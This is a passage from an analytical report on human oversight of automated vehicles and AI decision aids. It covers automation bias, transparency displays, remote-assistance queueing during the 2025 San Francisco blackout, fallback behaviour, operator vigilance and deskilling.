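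The result is more discouraging because the heatmaps sometimes showed the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted bones, where low density is a sign of age, and left out the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. So even a faithful explanation, which the tests in the previous section aim for, does little good if its reader does not recognise the fault it shows in the model.

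Experience only partly protects operators from being misled by wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong, compared with 80 and 20 percent for inexperienced radiologists. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the interface also offered a heatmap, and only five of the radiologists were very experienced.

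These drops overstate the harm from bad advice, because they are measured from figures that good advice had already raised. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated and cautions against applying the figures directly to practice. Still, the first ten mammograms resemble an operator's routine work, in which the machine is repeatedly right.

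Newer studies mostly had similar results. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent, and adding a map of influential pixels raised it only to 88.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a heatmap and a yes-or-no decision from the AI raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students.

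People can also act wrongly after correctly interpreting what they see. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave radiology residents misleading risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4 percent of the cases that residents classified correctly, they changed the treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate. Likewise, an operator could recognise the flashing lights and still press "proceed".

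### Persuasion and discernment

An explanation can raise accuracy just by making people agree more often, because most advice is right. Psychologists separate this effect from real discernment by comparing two rates: *H*, the share of correct advice that people accept, and *F*, the share of wrong advice that they accept. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the two rates on a bell curve:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

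where *z* converts a share into standard deviations. Suppose operators accept 80 percent of correct advice and 40 percent of wrong advice, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.1. An explanation then raises the rates to 90 and 57 percent. Sensitivity is unchanged, so the operators are no better at telling good advice from bad. But if the machine is right 95 percent of the time, their overall accuracy rises from 79 to 88 percent, while the number of wrong suggestions they accept grows by more than 40 percent. A company that looked only at accuracy would call this explanation a success.

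For the same reason, a study that tests only correct advice shows little about safety. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped, but all the advice it tested was correct, which the paper notes as a limitation.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested both reasons and confidence levels in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles, with advice from a system that was right 75 percent of the time. The screen always showed how the system weighted speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. In half the missions, it also showed how the system had calculated its advice and what it expected to happen under both plans. With the fuller display, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload.

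Roughly half the students also saw whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, but this had no overall benefit. When confidence was lower, they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and took longer. Dratsch had suggested showing confidence levels as a safeguard against automation bias, along with teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. On this evidence, a confidence label by itself mainly makes people more or less willing to agree. However, the labels had only two levels, and Tatasciore and colleagues cite an older experiment in which changing confidence displays made pilots less prone to automation bias when deciding how to deal with ice, although many of those pilots rejected all low-confidence advice.

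Other studies of giving operators reasons for advice have had mixed results. In two earlier experiments by Tatasciore's group, fuller displays improved sensitivity but also made people more inclined to agree with the advice. In a third experiment, by another team, fuller displays reduced sensitivity. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found that people used advice more accurately overall but rejected wrong advice no more or less often. Its participants also decided faster, perhaps because the display used icons and pictures instead of text.

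### The transparency model

Tatasciore's displays follow a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out for the US Army. *Situation awareness* means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The model has a matching level of information for each:

- Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and plan.
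- Level 2 covers its reasons and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, how likely they are and how uncertain the predictions are.

For a shuttle stopped at the hose, Level 1 might be "stopped, planning to continue straight on". Level 2 might be "camera model classifies the line on the road as a shadow", and Level 3 "predicted to clear it in four seconds; conflicting laser reading".

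*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a test with a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot through one of four displays. The first showed Level 1 information, the second added the robot's main reason, the third added predictions, and the fourth added information about uncertainty. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next actions better with the third display than with the second. They also trusted the robot most with the third display and reported no extra workload. The fourth display brought no further benefit.

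These effects were modest, with the display accounting for about 6 percent of the variation in understanding. The test measured whether people understood the robot, but an operator can understand what a robot is going to do without noticing that it is a mistake. Controlled evidence is scarce in general. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) found only 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work.

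Professionals use such displays differently from students because they have their own idea of the right answer. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked air traffic controllers to think aloud while two programs, Hawk and Falcon, directed simulated traffic. Hawk uses rules to select one instruction at a time, while Falcon optimises the plans of several aircraft together. For a chosen aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that the program treated as relevant, and for Falcon it also drew the planned routes.

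The marks let controllers diagnose mistakes. In one case, Hawk had flagged a slower aircraft because a faster one was catching up, but the speed difference was only 12 knots, which closes a gap by one nautical mile every five minutes. A controller called that "basically nothing". Falcon's complete plans were also useful, but "a lot to interpret". The displays did not simply persuade controllers, who lost trust in a program when it repeated a mistake. These findings are preliminary and come from comments, so they do not show how many errors controllers would catch in live traffic.

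An operator in a moving car has hardly any time to read. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) tested warnings given 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 seconds ahead, and one participant said that continuous beeping made people indifferent to the warnings. This is only one remark, but the shuttle operators, who had 38 false alarms for each real one, would probably recognise the feeling. Explanations given during driving can also be wrong, so *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) compared accurate explanations with ones that gave the right action but the wrong reason, and with ones that got both wrong. A wrong reason is much harder for a passenger to detect than a wrong action, because the passenger can feel whether the car is braking.

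### Displays of the constraints on safe action

Another approach, *ecological interface design*, shows the operator which actions are safe and leaves out the machine's reasoning. Engineers developed it for process plants. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) reviews its use by drivers, pilots and air traffic controllers.

In air traffic control, such a display can shade every combination of speed and direction that would bring two aircraft too close together. If **d** is the position of the other aircraft relative to one's own, **u** its velocity and *R* the minimum separation, the shaded set contains each velocity **v** for which

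|**d** + (**u** − **v**) *t*| < *R* at some time *t* within the look-ahead period

The shaded area looks like a triangle, and half the angle at its tip is arcsin(*R*/*d*), where *R* is the minimum separation and *d* is the distance between the aircraft. If *R* is 5 nautical miles, that half-angle is 30 degrees for an aircraft 10 nautical miles away and about 7 degrees for one 40 nautical miles away. A controller can see at a glance whether a suggested course falls in the shaded area, without knowing how the computer chose it. The controller can also see other safe courses and may reject sound advice because one of them looks better.

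The shading is only as accurate as the data behind it. If the reported position of an aircraft 40 miles away is off by 5 miles sideways, the triangle turns by about 7 degrees, and a strip of dangerous courses appears safe. A street plan that shades solid obstacles for the shuttle's operator would show the hose only if it used the laser's data. In Austin, the display would have had to detect the active signals before shading the road beside the bus.

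*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) comes closest to a direct comparison. In the experiment, 180 people decided whether to land a probe on Mars, with advice from a computer that was right 60 percent of the time and failed in certain weather. Some saw the landing conditions (navigation, weather and entry angle), others saw a one-sentence explanation of the advice, some saw both and some saw neither. Accuracy was about 70 percent with neither and about 80 percent with either or both. People who saw only the explanation changed their minds to match the computer slightly more often, while those who saw the conditions were better at identifying when it failed.

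This favours showing the situation before the machine's reasons, but the support is limited. The computer's failures depended on the weather, which was what the conditions screen showed. There was no time limit, and two of the four groups came from earlier experiments. The difference in changed decisions is also less certain than the paper reports. The paper gives a probability below 0.0001 that chance alone would produce such a result, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.02.

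A picture of the constraints is probably more useful than the model's reasons to a remote assistant who has to decide whether a shuttle may move. Reasons help when the operator has to decide whether the machine has misunderstood the task, as the controllers had to with Hawk. A request can include both if the reasons are short and come second.

### A procedure for a request

For the fire hose, a complete request might look like this:

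| Part | On the operator's screen |
| --- | --- |
| What is asked | "What is the marked object?", then "Wait, turn round or drive over it?" |
| Why now | "Stopped because laser and camera disagree." |
| What was observed | Five seconds of video with the time of recording, and a laser profile of a line 6 cm high across both lanes |
| What is uncertain | "Solid object or shadow? Laser indicates solid; camera model indicates shadow." |
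| How long remains | "No deadline. Two cars are waiting behind." |
| Without an answer | "The shuttle stays where it is." |

The operator should see the video and the laser profile first, and say what the object is before the camera model's label appears. Entering this observation takes a few seconds, but it makes the operator look at the street. In *Fault management in supervisory control*, thirty maritime students diagnosed faults with one of two support tools that gave the same advice. One tool required them to enter the symptoms, and the other showed the correct action immediately. Students who did not enter the symptoms took more wrong actions.

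The software can then compare the observation with the chosen action. If the operator enters "hose" and selects "drive over it", the shuttle should reject the combination and prompt the operator again. This addresses the mistake the radiology residents made when they classified an image correctly but then followed the wrong advice.

The line on uncertainty describes a specific disagreement that the operator can investigate, whereas "72 percent confident" would not tell them what to look for. The line on time is useful even when there is no deadline, because without it an operator may assume that a stopped shuttle is urgent and hurry for no reason. For a moving vehicle, this line should give the seconds left before the vehicle starts its own stop. The system must never treat the operator's failure to respond as permission to proceed.

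This procedure is too slow to use for every request. The fleet's monitor raises about 74 alarms an hour, and nearly all are false, so "proceed" is usually the right answer. At two minutes each, the requests would fill 148 of the 180 operator-minutes available in an hour. If only the ten requests an hour that involve school buses, emergency crews or people on foot get the full procedure, and the other 64 take a minute each, the total falls to 84 minutes. The shuttle has to sort the requests without relying on the component in doubt, for example by using the map, the laser and the time of the school run. A hose that the software takes for an empty bag would still get the short version, so any disagreement between sensors should trigger the full procedure.

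No published experiment has tested this whole procedure. Asking for an observation first rests on evidence from students and simulated tasks, and the check on combinations is an inference from a study of radiologists.

### Who decides, and how control returns

In remote assistance the vehicle keeps control of its movement, but that does not determine whether its judgement or the operator's prevails when they disagree. A sensible default is for the vehicle to move only when both judge the path safe. If the shuttle wrongly judged a path safe in 2.6 percent of cases and operators did so in 2 percent, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.05 percent. The shuttle loses this protection if it replaces its own judgement with the operator's, as the car in Austin appears to have done.

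The default can also cause a deadlock. If a firefighter needs the street cleared and the shuttle will not cross a harmless line of paint, somebody must be able to overrule it. A senior operator with live video could do so, provided the shuttle moves at walking pace and the operator records the reason. A firefighter or police officer at the scene can see more than anyone at a screen, so the remote operator should normally follow their directions.

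Authority over one vehicle is different from authority over the fleet. Shepardson reports that Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its vehicles would obey the law, and that Waymo refused. Koopman asks whether people outside the company should take part in these decisions. An agent answering a single prompt cannot make such decisions, however good the screen is. But an operator who sees the same mistake for the third time in a morning should be able to pause the service in that area while a manager investigates.

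Control should return to the system in steps. The operator's answer applies to one object, in one place, for a short time such as 30 seconds. The shuttle displays what it is about to do, much as a pilot reads an instruction back to a controller, and the operator confirms it. Immediately before moving, the shuttle compares the scene with the one in the video. If a stop arm has come out or a person has stepped into the road, the answer lapses and the shuttle does not move. The operator keeps watching until the shuttle has passed the object, and only then closes the request.

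After an accident, the vehicle should not resume its journey just because an operator has answered a question. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January, a remote agent called emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The car stayed there until the police arrived, the NTSB reports. The child had minor injuries. A rule for the shuttles could require a named person to inspect the vehicle and its log before it carries passengers again.

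## Staffing, training and fallback when no one answers

Even a clear request goes unanswered while every operator is busy with another one. How long a vehicle waits depends on how many operators are on duty, how long each answer takes, and whether requests arrive independently or all at once.

### How long a shuttle waits

The shuttle fleet's monitor raises about 74 alarms an hour, nearly all of them false. If each takes a minute to handle, the three operators spend 41 percent of their time on alarms. A shuttle still has to wait if its request arrives while all three are busy.

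A. K. Erlang, a Danish mathematician who worked for a telephone company, published a formula for this chance in 1917. Let *a* be the average number of busy operators, here 74/60, or 1.23. For three operators,

P(wait) = *B* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2 + *B*), where *B* = (*a*³/6) × 3/(3 − *a*)

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that answer times vary at random around their average. Here *B* is 0.53, so about 15 percent of requests have to wait. Dividing that share by the spare capacity of 106 requests an hour gives the average wait over all requests, which is about 5 seconds. The unlucky 15 percent wait 34 seconds on average. Small changes to the arrangement make a large difference:

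| Arrangement | Requests that wait | Average wait over all requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three operators, one minute per answer | 15% | 5 seconds |
| The same, with one operator on a break | 47% | 37 seconds |
| Three operators, each with their own third of the fleet | 41% | 42 seconds |
| Three operators, two minutes per answer | 68% | 2 minutes 34 seconds |

Operators should therefore share one queue, with someone to cover their breaks. May Mobility's letter to Senator Markey describes ten-minute breaks after every 75 minutes of work, plus lunch, which leaves 6 hours 55 minutes of active work per shift. On that schedule, keeping three seats filled day and night takes about 15 full-time employees, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

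Now suppose a citywide power cut turns off the traffic lights, so that each shuttle needs help after every five minutes of driving. If operators answered at once, the fleet would make 2,000 requests an hour. The three operators can still answer only 180 an hour, so each shuttle gets an answer about every 67 minutes. In that time, it drives for five minutes, gets help for one and waits for about an hour.

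At any moment, about 15 shuttles would be driving and 182 would be waiting. At least 160 would be at a standstill within ten minutes. Answering every shuttle promptly would take at least 34 operators, and no company would keep that many on duty for a day that comes once every few years. The company could instead cut the fleet to 18 shuttles, the most that three operators can support at this rate, or find a way to eliminate the shuttles' requests for help.

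### The San Francisco blackout

Something similar happened on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in requests created a backlog, and some vehicles stood at junctions until an assistant was free.

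The city's side of the story is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two filings give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
| About 5 pm | Requests to Waymo's remote assistants rise well above normal. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
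| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car that is blocking a fire crew on its way to a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports than at any other time that day. |

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In over 96 percent of them the vehicle eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest, at most 63 cases. This matches the "at least 63" retrievals that SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported after a hearing in March. SFCTA also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with vehicles. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had ordinary causes such as congestion.

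The city found 42 separate reports of incidents with driverless vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. This is probably an undercount, since staff in an emergency have more urgent work than filing reports. Seven of the incidents blocked a bus or tram, delaying one by 41 minutes.

The telephone queue failed along with the queue for remote assistance. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers had a similar problem in June 2025, when they made five calls during another emergency without getting an effective response.

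The backlog does not explain everything, because the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before requests surged. Suspending the service did not solve the problem quickly, presumably because cars returning to the depot still have to cross dark junctions.

The underlying mistake was to plan for independent requests. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they worked in smaller outages. Answering an unnecessary question from one car takes an assistant a few seconds, but hundreds of cars asked similar questions at once for the same reason. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary by Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, also suggests that poor handling of the queue can make delays compound. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so if an assistant answers the oldest request first, the answer may go to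 a car that cannot move until the one in front does.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. Marking regions should help much more than hiring, because it removes the requests instead of answering them faster.

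It also means that one instruction replaces hundreds of separate human checks. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that no longer requests a human check has to read the officer's gestures correctly. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its entire fleet in November 2026, partly because vehicles had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Nobody has linked that fault to the new instruction, but it matters more during a blackout, when police may have to replace traffic lights.

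Since then, other events have stopped several Waymo cars at once. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, cars ran out of battery in the traffic jam and made it worse. They took several hours to clear. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026) reports that cars got stuck on flooded streets that day. This time Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused the service at about 11 am. Reducing the fleet before a predictable emergency is the right idea, because parked cars don't need remote assistance.

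### New rules in California

Since 1 July 2026, the state's new rules have required companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The staff who answer must know what the vehicle is doing, and remote assistants must be able to immobilise a vehicle or bring it to a controlled stop. No comparable limit applies to how long a vehicle may wait for its own remote assistant.

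Companies must now report each "immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several vehicles stopped together. But the definition covers only vehicles that somebody has to retrieve or drive away, so a car that blocks a junction for 50 minutes and then drives on by itself does not count. These reports would omit more than 96 percent of the stops in the blackout. The utilities commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo treats it as confidential and released the December total voluntarily.

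### What companies disclose about staffing

Applying Erlang's formula to a real fleet requires the number of operators, the time per answer and the rate of requests. All seven companies withheld the rate of requests from Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

Waymo's answers come closest to being useful. Its February ratio of one assistant to 43 vehicles is out of date because the fleet had grown to 4,488 by November. If the number of assistants had stayed the same, each would have had about 64 vehicles by then. Waymo told the senator in its letter that staffing will change as the need for help falls. In the same letter, it treats the ratio of operators to vehicles as a trade secret, even though it gives both numbers.

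The letter also says that assistants answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the vehicle resolves most questions before an assistant replies. If so, assistants probably have plenty of spare capacity on a normal day. The average would still be short even if it included a few hours like those in San Francisco, so a regulator should ask for the longest waits as well as the average.

The companies' answers on delay, remote driving and working hours varied:

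| Company | One-way connection delay | Remote driving | Typical shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | Not given | None | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | None | 8¼ hours, including 80 minutes of breaks |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | None | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | 7½ hours of active work |
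| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | None | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | At worst 333 ms | None | Not given |

Tesla's operators can start driving a vehicle only when it is stationary or nearly so. A Waymo tool lets specialists prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road. Waymo says nobody has used it outside training.

The senator's report discusses connection delay at length, which is reasonable for remote driving. For remote assistance, the wait for a free operator can matter far more. Connection delay differs by a tenth of a second between Waymo's American and overseas centres, while a shuttle in the hypothetical blackout waits an hour.

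Zoox described the most relevant safeguard, saying it monitors how busy its operators are and can move work to another centre, call in more staff or reduce the number of robotaxis. A company that does this can limit the queue of requests even if it misjudges how often they arrive, provided it acts within minutes.

Lawmakers have mostly proposed other remedies. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and announced legislation on operators' location, qualifications and connection delay, with reporting requirements. NBC Palm Springs (2026) reports that a California bill introduced by State Senator Dave Cortese would set ratios of remote operators to vehicles. A ratio is easy to inspect, but it can stay the same while waiting times change. The shuttle fleet has one operator to 67 vehicles both on the day when requests wait 5 seconds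 and on the day when they wait an hour. A limit on waiting time, tested with a simulated blackout, would better meet the public's needs.

### Delivery robots in Seoul

*A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports that one operator in Seoul can supervise more than 20 delivery robots, up from two or three at the start, because interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original rate. Its account of the service draws on The Korea Times, where *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports results from Woowa Brothers, the company that runs the robots. *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* (Lim, 2026) also attributes the 99.2 percent to the company. These are company figures, and none of the three articles adds an independent count.

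The whole fleet is "more than 20" robots, so the ratio appears to mean that one person can look after all of them. That is a real improvement on two or three robots per person, but it does not show that ten people could look after 200, particularly if a snowstorm stopped every robot at once.

The 99.2 percent is also a share of distance, although the headline refers to journeys. A robot that needed an operator for 10 metres of every 1,250-metre trip would reach 99.2 percent while needing help on every trip. At 7,000 km a month, the remaining 0.8 percent is about 56 km. At a walking pace of 4 km/h, that is 14 hours of remote driving a month, or about 3 percent of the time the robots operate. One operator could easily manage that, even with extra time to look around before moving.

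One operator for every 20 robots is more staff per vehicle than Waymo or the shuttle fleet has, but the jobs are different. Rojas describes operators who steer the robots, which takes longer than answering a question. A stalled robot on a pavement is also mostly a nuisance to pedestrians, while a stalled car can hold up an ambulance.

### When stopping is dangerous

If nobody answers, the vehicle has to fall back on its minimal risk condition. Motional says in its letter to the senator that its cars stop and wait for staff to arrive if operators can't resolve the problem remotely. Waymo says in its letter that its cars can drive on without a connection until they find a suitable place to pull over.

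In San Francisco, though, the waiting cars had a connection, but no one answered. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard, so that not every stop qualifies. He suggests that a system that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not is arguably Level 3, because it still depends on a person to get it out of trouble. This seems right as a test of the design, whatever label the company uses.

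A stop can also cause a crash. The California State Assembly cites an analysis in which 58 percent of the crashes reported by driverless-car companies in the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. The figure does not show how many of these crashes followed an unnecessary stop, but it is a reason to treat hard braking as a risk.

The opposite mistake, moving when the vehicle should stay stopped, can be worse. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then started moving again with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet.

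Engineers whom Cruise hired to investigate found that the car moved because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was trying to pull over to a safer place. In a recall the following month, Cruise changed the software to keep the car stationary after crashes of this kind. No remote operator could have prevented the dragging, because it was over within seconds.

California withdrew Cruise's driverless permits, and the company never got them back. The withdrawal followed claims that Cruise had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging.

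The cars in the blackout should have moved out of the way, and the Cruise car should have stayed where it was. No single fallback is safe in both situations, so designers have to specify several and work out what the vehicle needs to know to choose between them. For the shuttles, the list might begin like this:

| Situation | Fallback without an operator | What the shuttle has to detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
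| Dark traffic lights | Cross as at a four-way stop, then park at the kerb | Whether police are directing traffic |
| Stopped on a level crossing | Clear the tracks, then stop | Its position on the map |
| Flood water ahead | Stop before the water and turn back | Where the water begins |
| Possible contact with a person | Stay still until somebody has looked under the shuttle | That it has touched something |

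The last row should override the others, because a shuttle that wrongly moves may kill someone, while one that wrongly stays still blocks a street. Level crossings are a difficult exception, since staying on one could kill everyone on board. Designers should plan routes that avoid them where they can.

Each fallback also needs a limit on how long a shuttle waits for an operator before carrying it out. On a normal day, 2.6 percent of requests wait more than a minute and about 0.4 percent wait more than two. If shuttles in a traffic lane carried out their fallback after two minutes, this would happen about once every three hours across the whole fleet. In the blackout, nearly every shuttle would do it, and the streets would need enough kerb space for 200 shuttles. A company can check beforehand whether that space exists, and the check should include its depots, because power cuts at Waymo's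 own facilities had disrupted its operations by 3 pm.

### Attention

Staffing levels don't measure whether the people on duty are paying attention. In the best-known failure, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A human operator sat behind the wheel to watch the system and take over if needed.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her and did not predict her path correctly. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed a one-second delay before the car could brake hard. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The board concluded that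 an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The board named the operator's choice to watch a phone as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for poor oversight and for failing to guard against complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. Afterwards it went back to two and added a system that monitored the operator's attention in real time.

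A more conscientious operator would also have struggled to stay attentive. In experiments for the Royal Air Force, published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. Although they wanted to do well and had no phones to distract them, they missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour.

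Remote assistants answer one request after another, so their work is more like screening hundreds of harmless bags at an airport than watching a dial. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

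In the shuttle fleet, 2.6 percent of alarms are real, so the operators are much nearer the second condition. The 2 percent operator error rate used earlier may therefore be too optimistic for real alarms. If operators missed 30 percent of the 1.9 real alarms an hour, they would approve an unsafe action about once every 1.75 hours. The experiment used students and quick decisions, so the true figure could be much lower, but a company can't assume that its operators are unaffected.

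### Loss of skill

Bainbridge predicted that people would lose skills they no longer used, and there is now some evidence of this with learned models. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight growths during bowel examinations. They compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4 percent after (95 percent interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 points).

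A fall of a fifth within months is worrying, particularly in doctors who had each done more than 2,000 examinations. But this was an observational study, so other changes may have contributed. The centres were busier in the second period, for example, and doctors may have been more tired or hurried. It is also unclear whether the doctors had lost the ability to find growths or just the habit of searching carefully without highlights, which should be easier to restore.

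Different skills seem to fade at different rates. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' manual control was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. For a remote assistant, the equivalent would be working out why a street looks wrong. Training that mainly practises using the controls would leave out the skill most likely to fade.

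### Remedies

Mackworth found that immediate feedback on missed signals prevented the usual decline in detection, as did alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of other activity. By that standard, May Mobility's break after 75 minutes is sensible and Aurora's 12-hour shifts look long, although Aurora's staff also take breaks and respond to requests instead of watching continuously.

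Temporarily giving people back an automated task can also help them notice failures. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people fly a simulation while an automatic system monitored the engines. Those who did the engine task by hand for ten minutes midway through were better afterwards at noticing when the automation failed. A shuttle operator could similarly spend part of each shift assessing scenes without seeing the model's answer.

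Operators who rarely see hazards may need extra practice at spotting them. Wolfe's team later found that people spotted more rare targets after short bursts of practice, with feedback, on pictures in which targets were common. However, they also became more willing to report targets that were not there. Some airport X-ray systems use a related idea and insert images of fictional weapons among the real bags.

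If each shuttle operator received two staged hazards an hour, the share of requests with a real or staged hazard would rise from 2.6 to about 10 percent, while total requests would rise only from 74 to 80 an hour. Operators would not be able to tell which requests were staged until they had answered. The software would have to send staged requests only when the queue was short and never connect them to a moving vehicle.

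Letting operators correct a mistake may be the easiest remedy. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that many misses in experiments like Wolfe's came from people who pressed the usual key too fast and noticed at once. When they could take back their last answer, the extra misses disappeared. In later experiments with harder images, such as luggage X-rays, people still missed many rare targets. Even so, a three-second pause before a stationary shuttle acts on "proceed" would give the operator time to cancel and barely delay the trip.

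The companies use some of these ideas. Waymo trains its assistants on recordings of real events, immediately suspends their certification after a mistake until they retrain, and recertifies everyone every six months. May Mobility turns badly handled requests into simulations. Tesla's software monitors for signs of inattention. These measures are plausible, but none of the seven letters includes an error rate from before or after any of them.

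## Testing the human and the machine together

A useful test covers everything from the first sign of trouble to the shuttle's next movement. A company that separately measures how often its monitor detects failures and how often its operators answer correctly may still not know whether the two together would keep a shuttle from driving over a fire hose. Operators in a practice session start with a request already on the screen, but in service the request may come with five seconds left or not at all.

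### How three good results combine

Suppose that in separate tests the monitor detects 95 percent of failures, operators answer 90 percent of requests in time, and 90 percent of their decisions are correct. If the three steps fail independently, the share of failures caught is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

The fleet has two failures an hour, so 77 percent leaves about 11 unsafe actions a day.

The steps are rarely independent. The three averages alone are consistent with any result from 75 to 90 percent. The result is 75 percent if no failure is lost at more than one step (5 + 10 + 10 = 25 percent lost), and 90 percent if the missed detections and late answers all involve the same failures as the wrong decisions.

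Some overlap is likely, because a scene that confuses the monitor often confuses the operator too. Suppose a fifth of failures are hard in this way, such as a hose in the dark:

| | Ordinary failures (80%) | Hard failures (20%) | All failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detected | 99% | 79% | 95% |
| Answered in time | 98% | 58% | 90% |
| Decided correctly | 98% | 58% | 90% |
| Caught | 95% | 27% | 81% |

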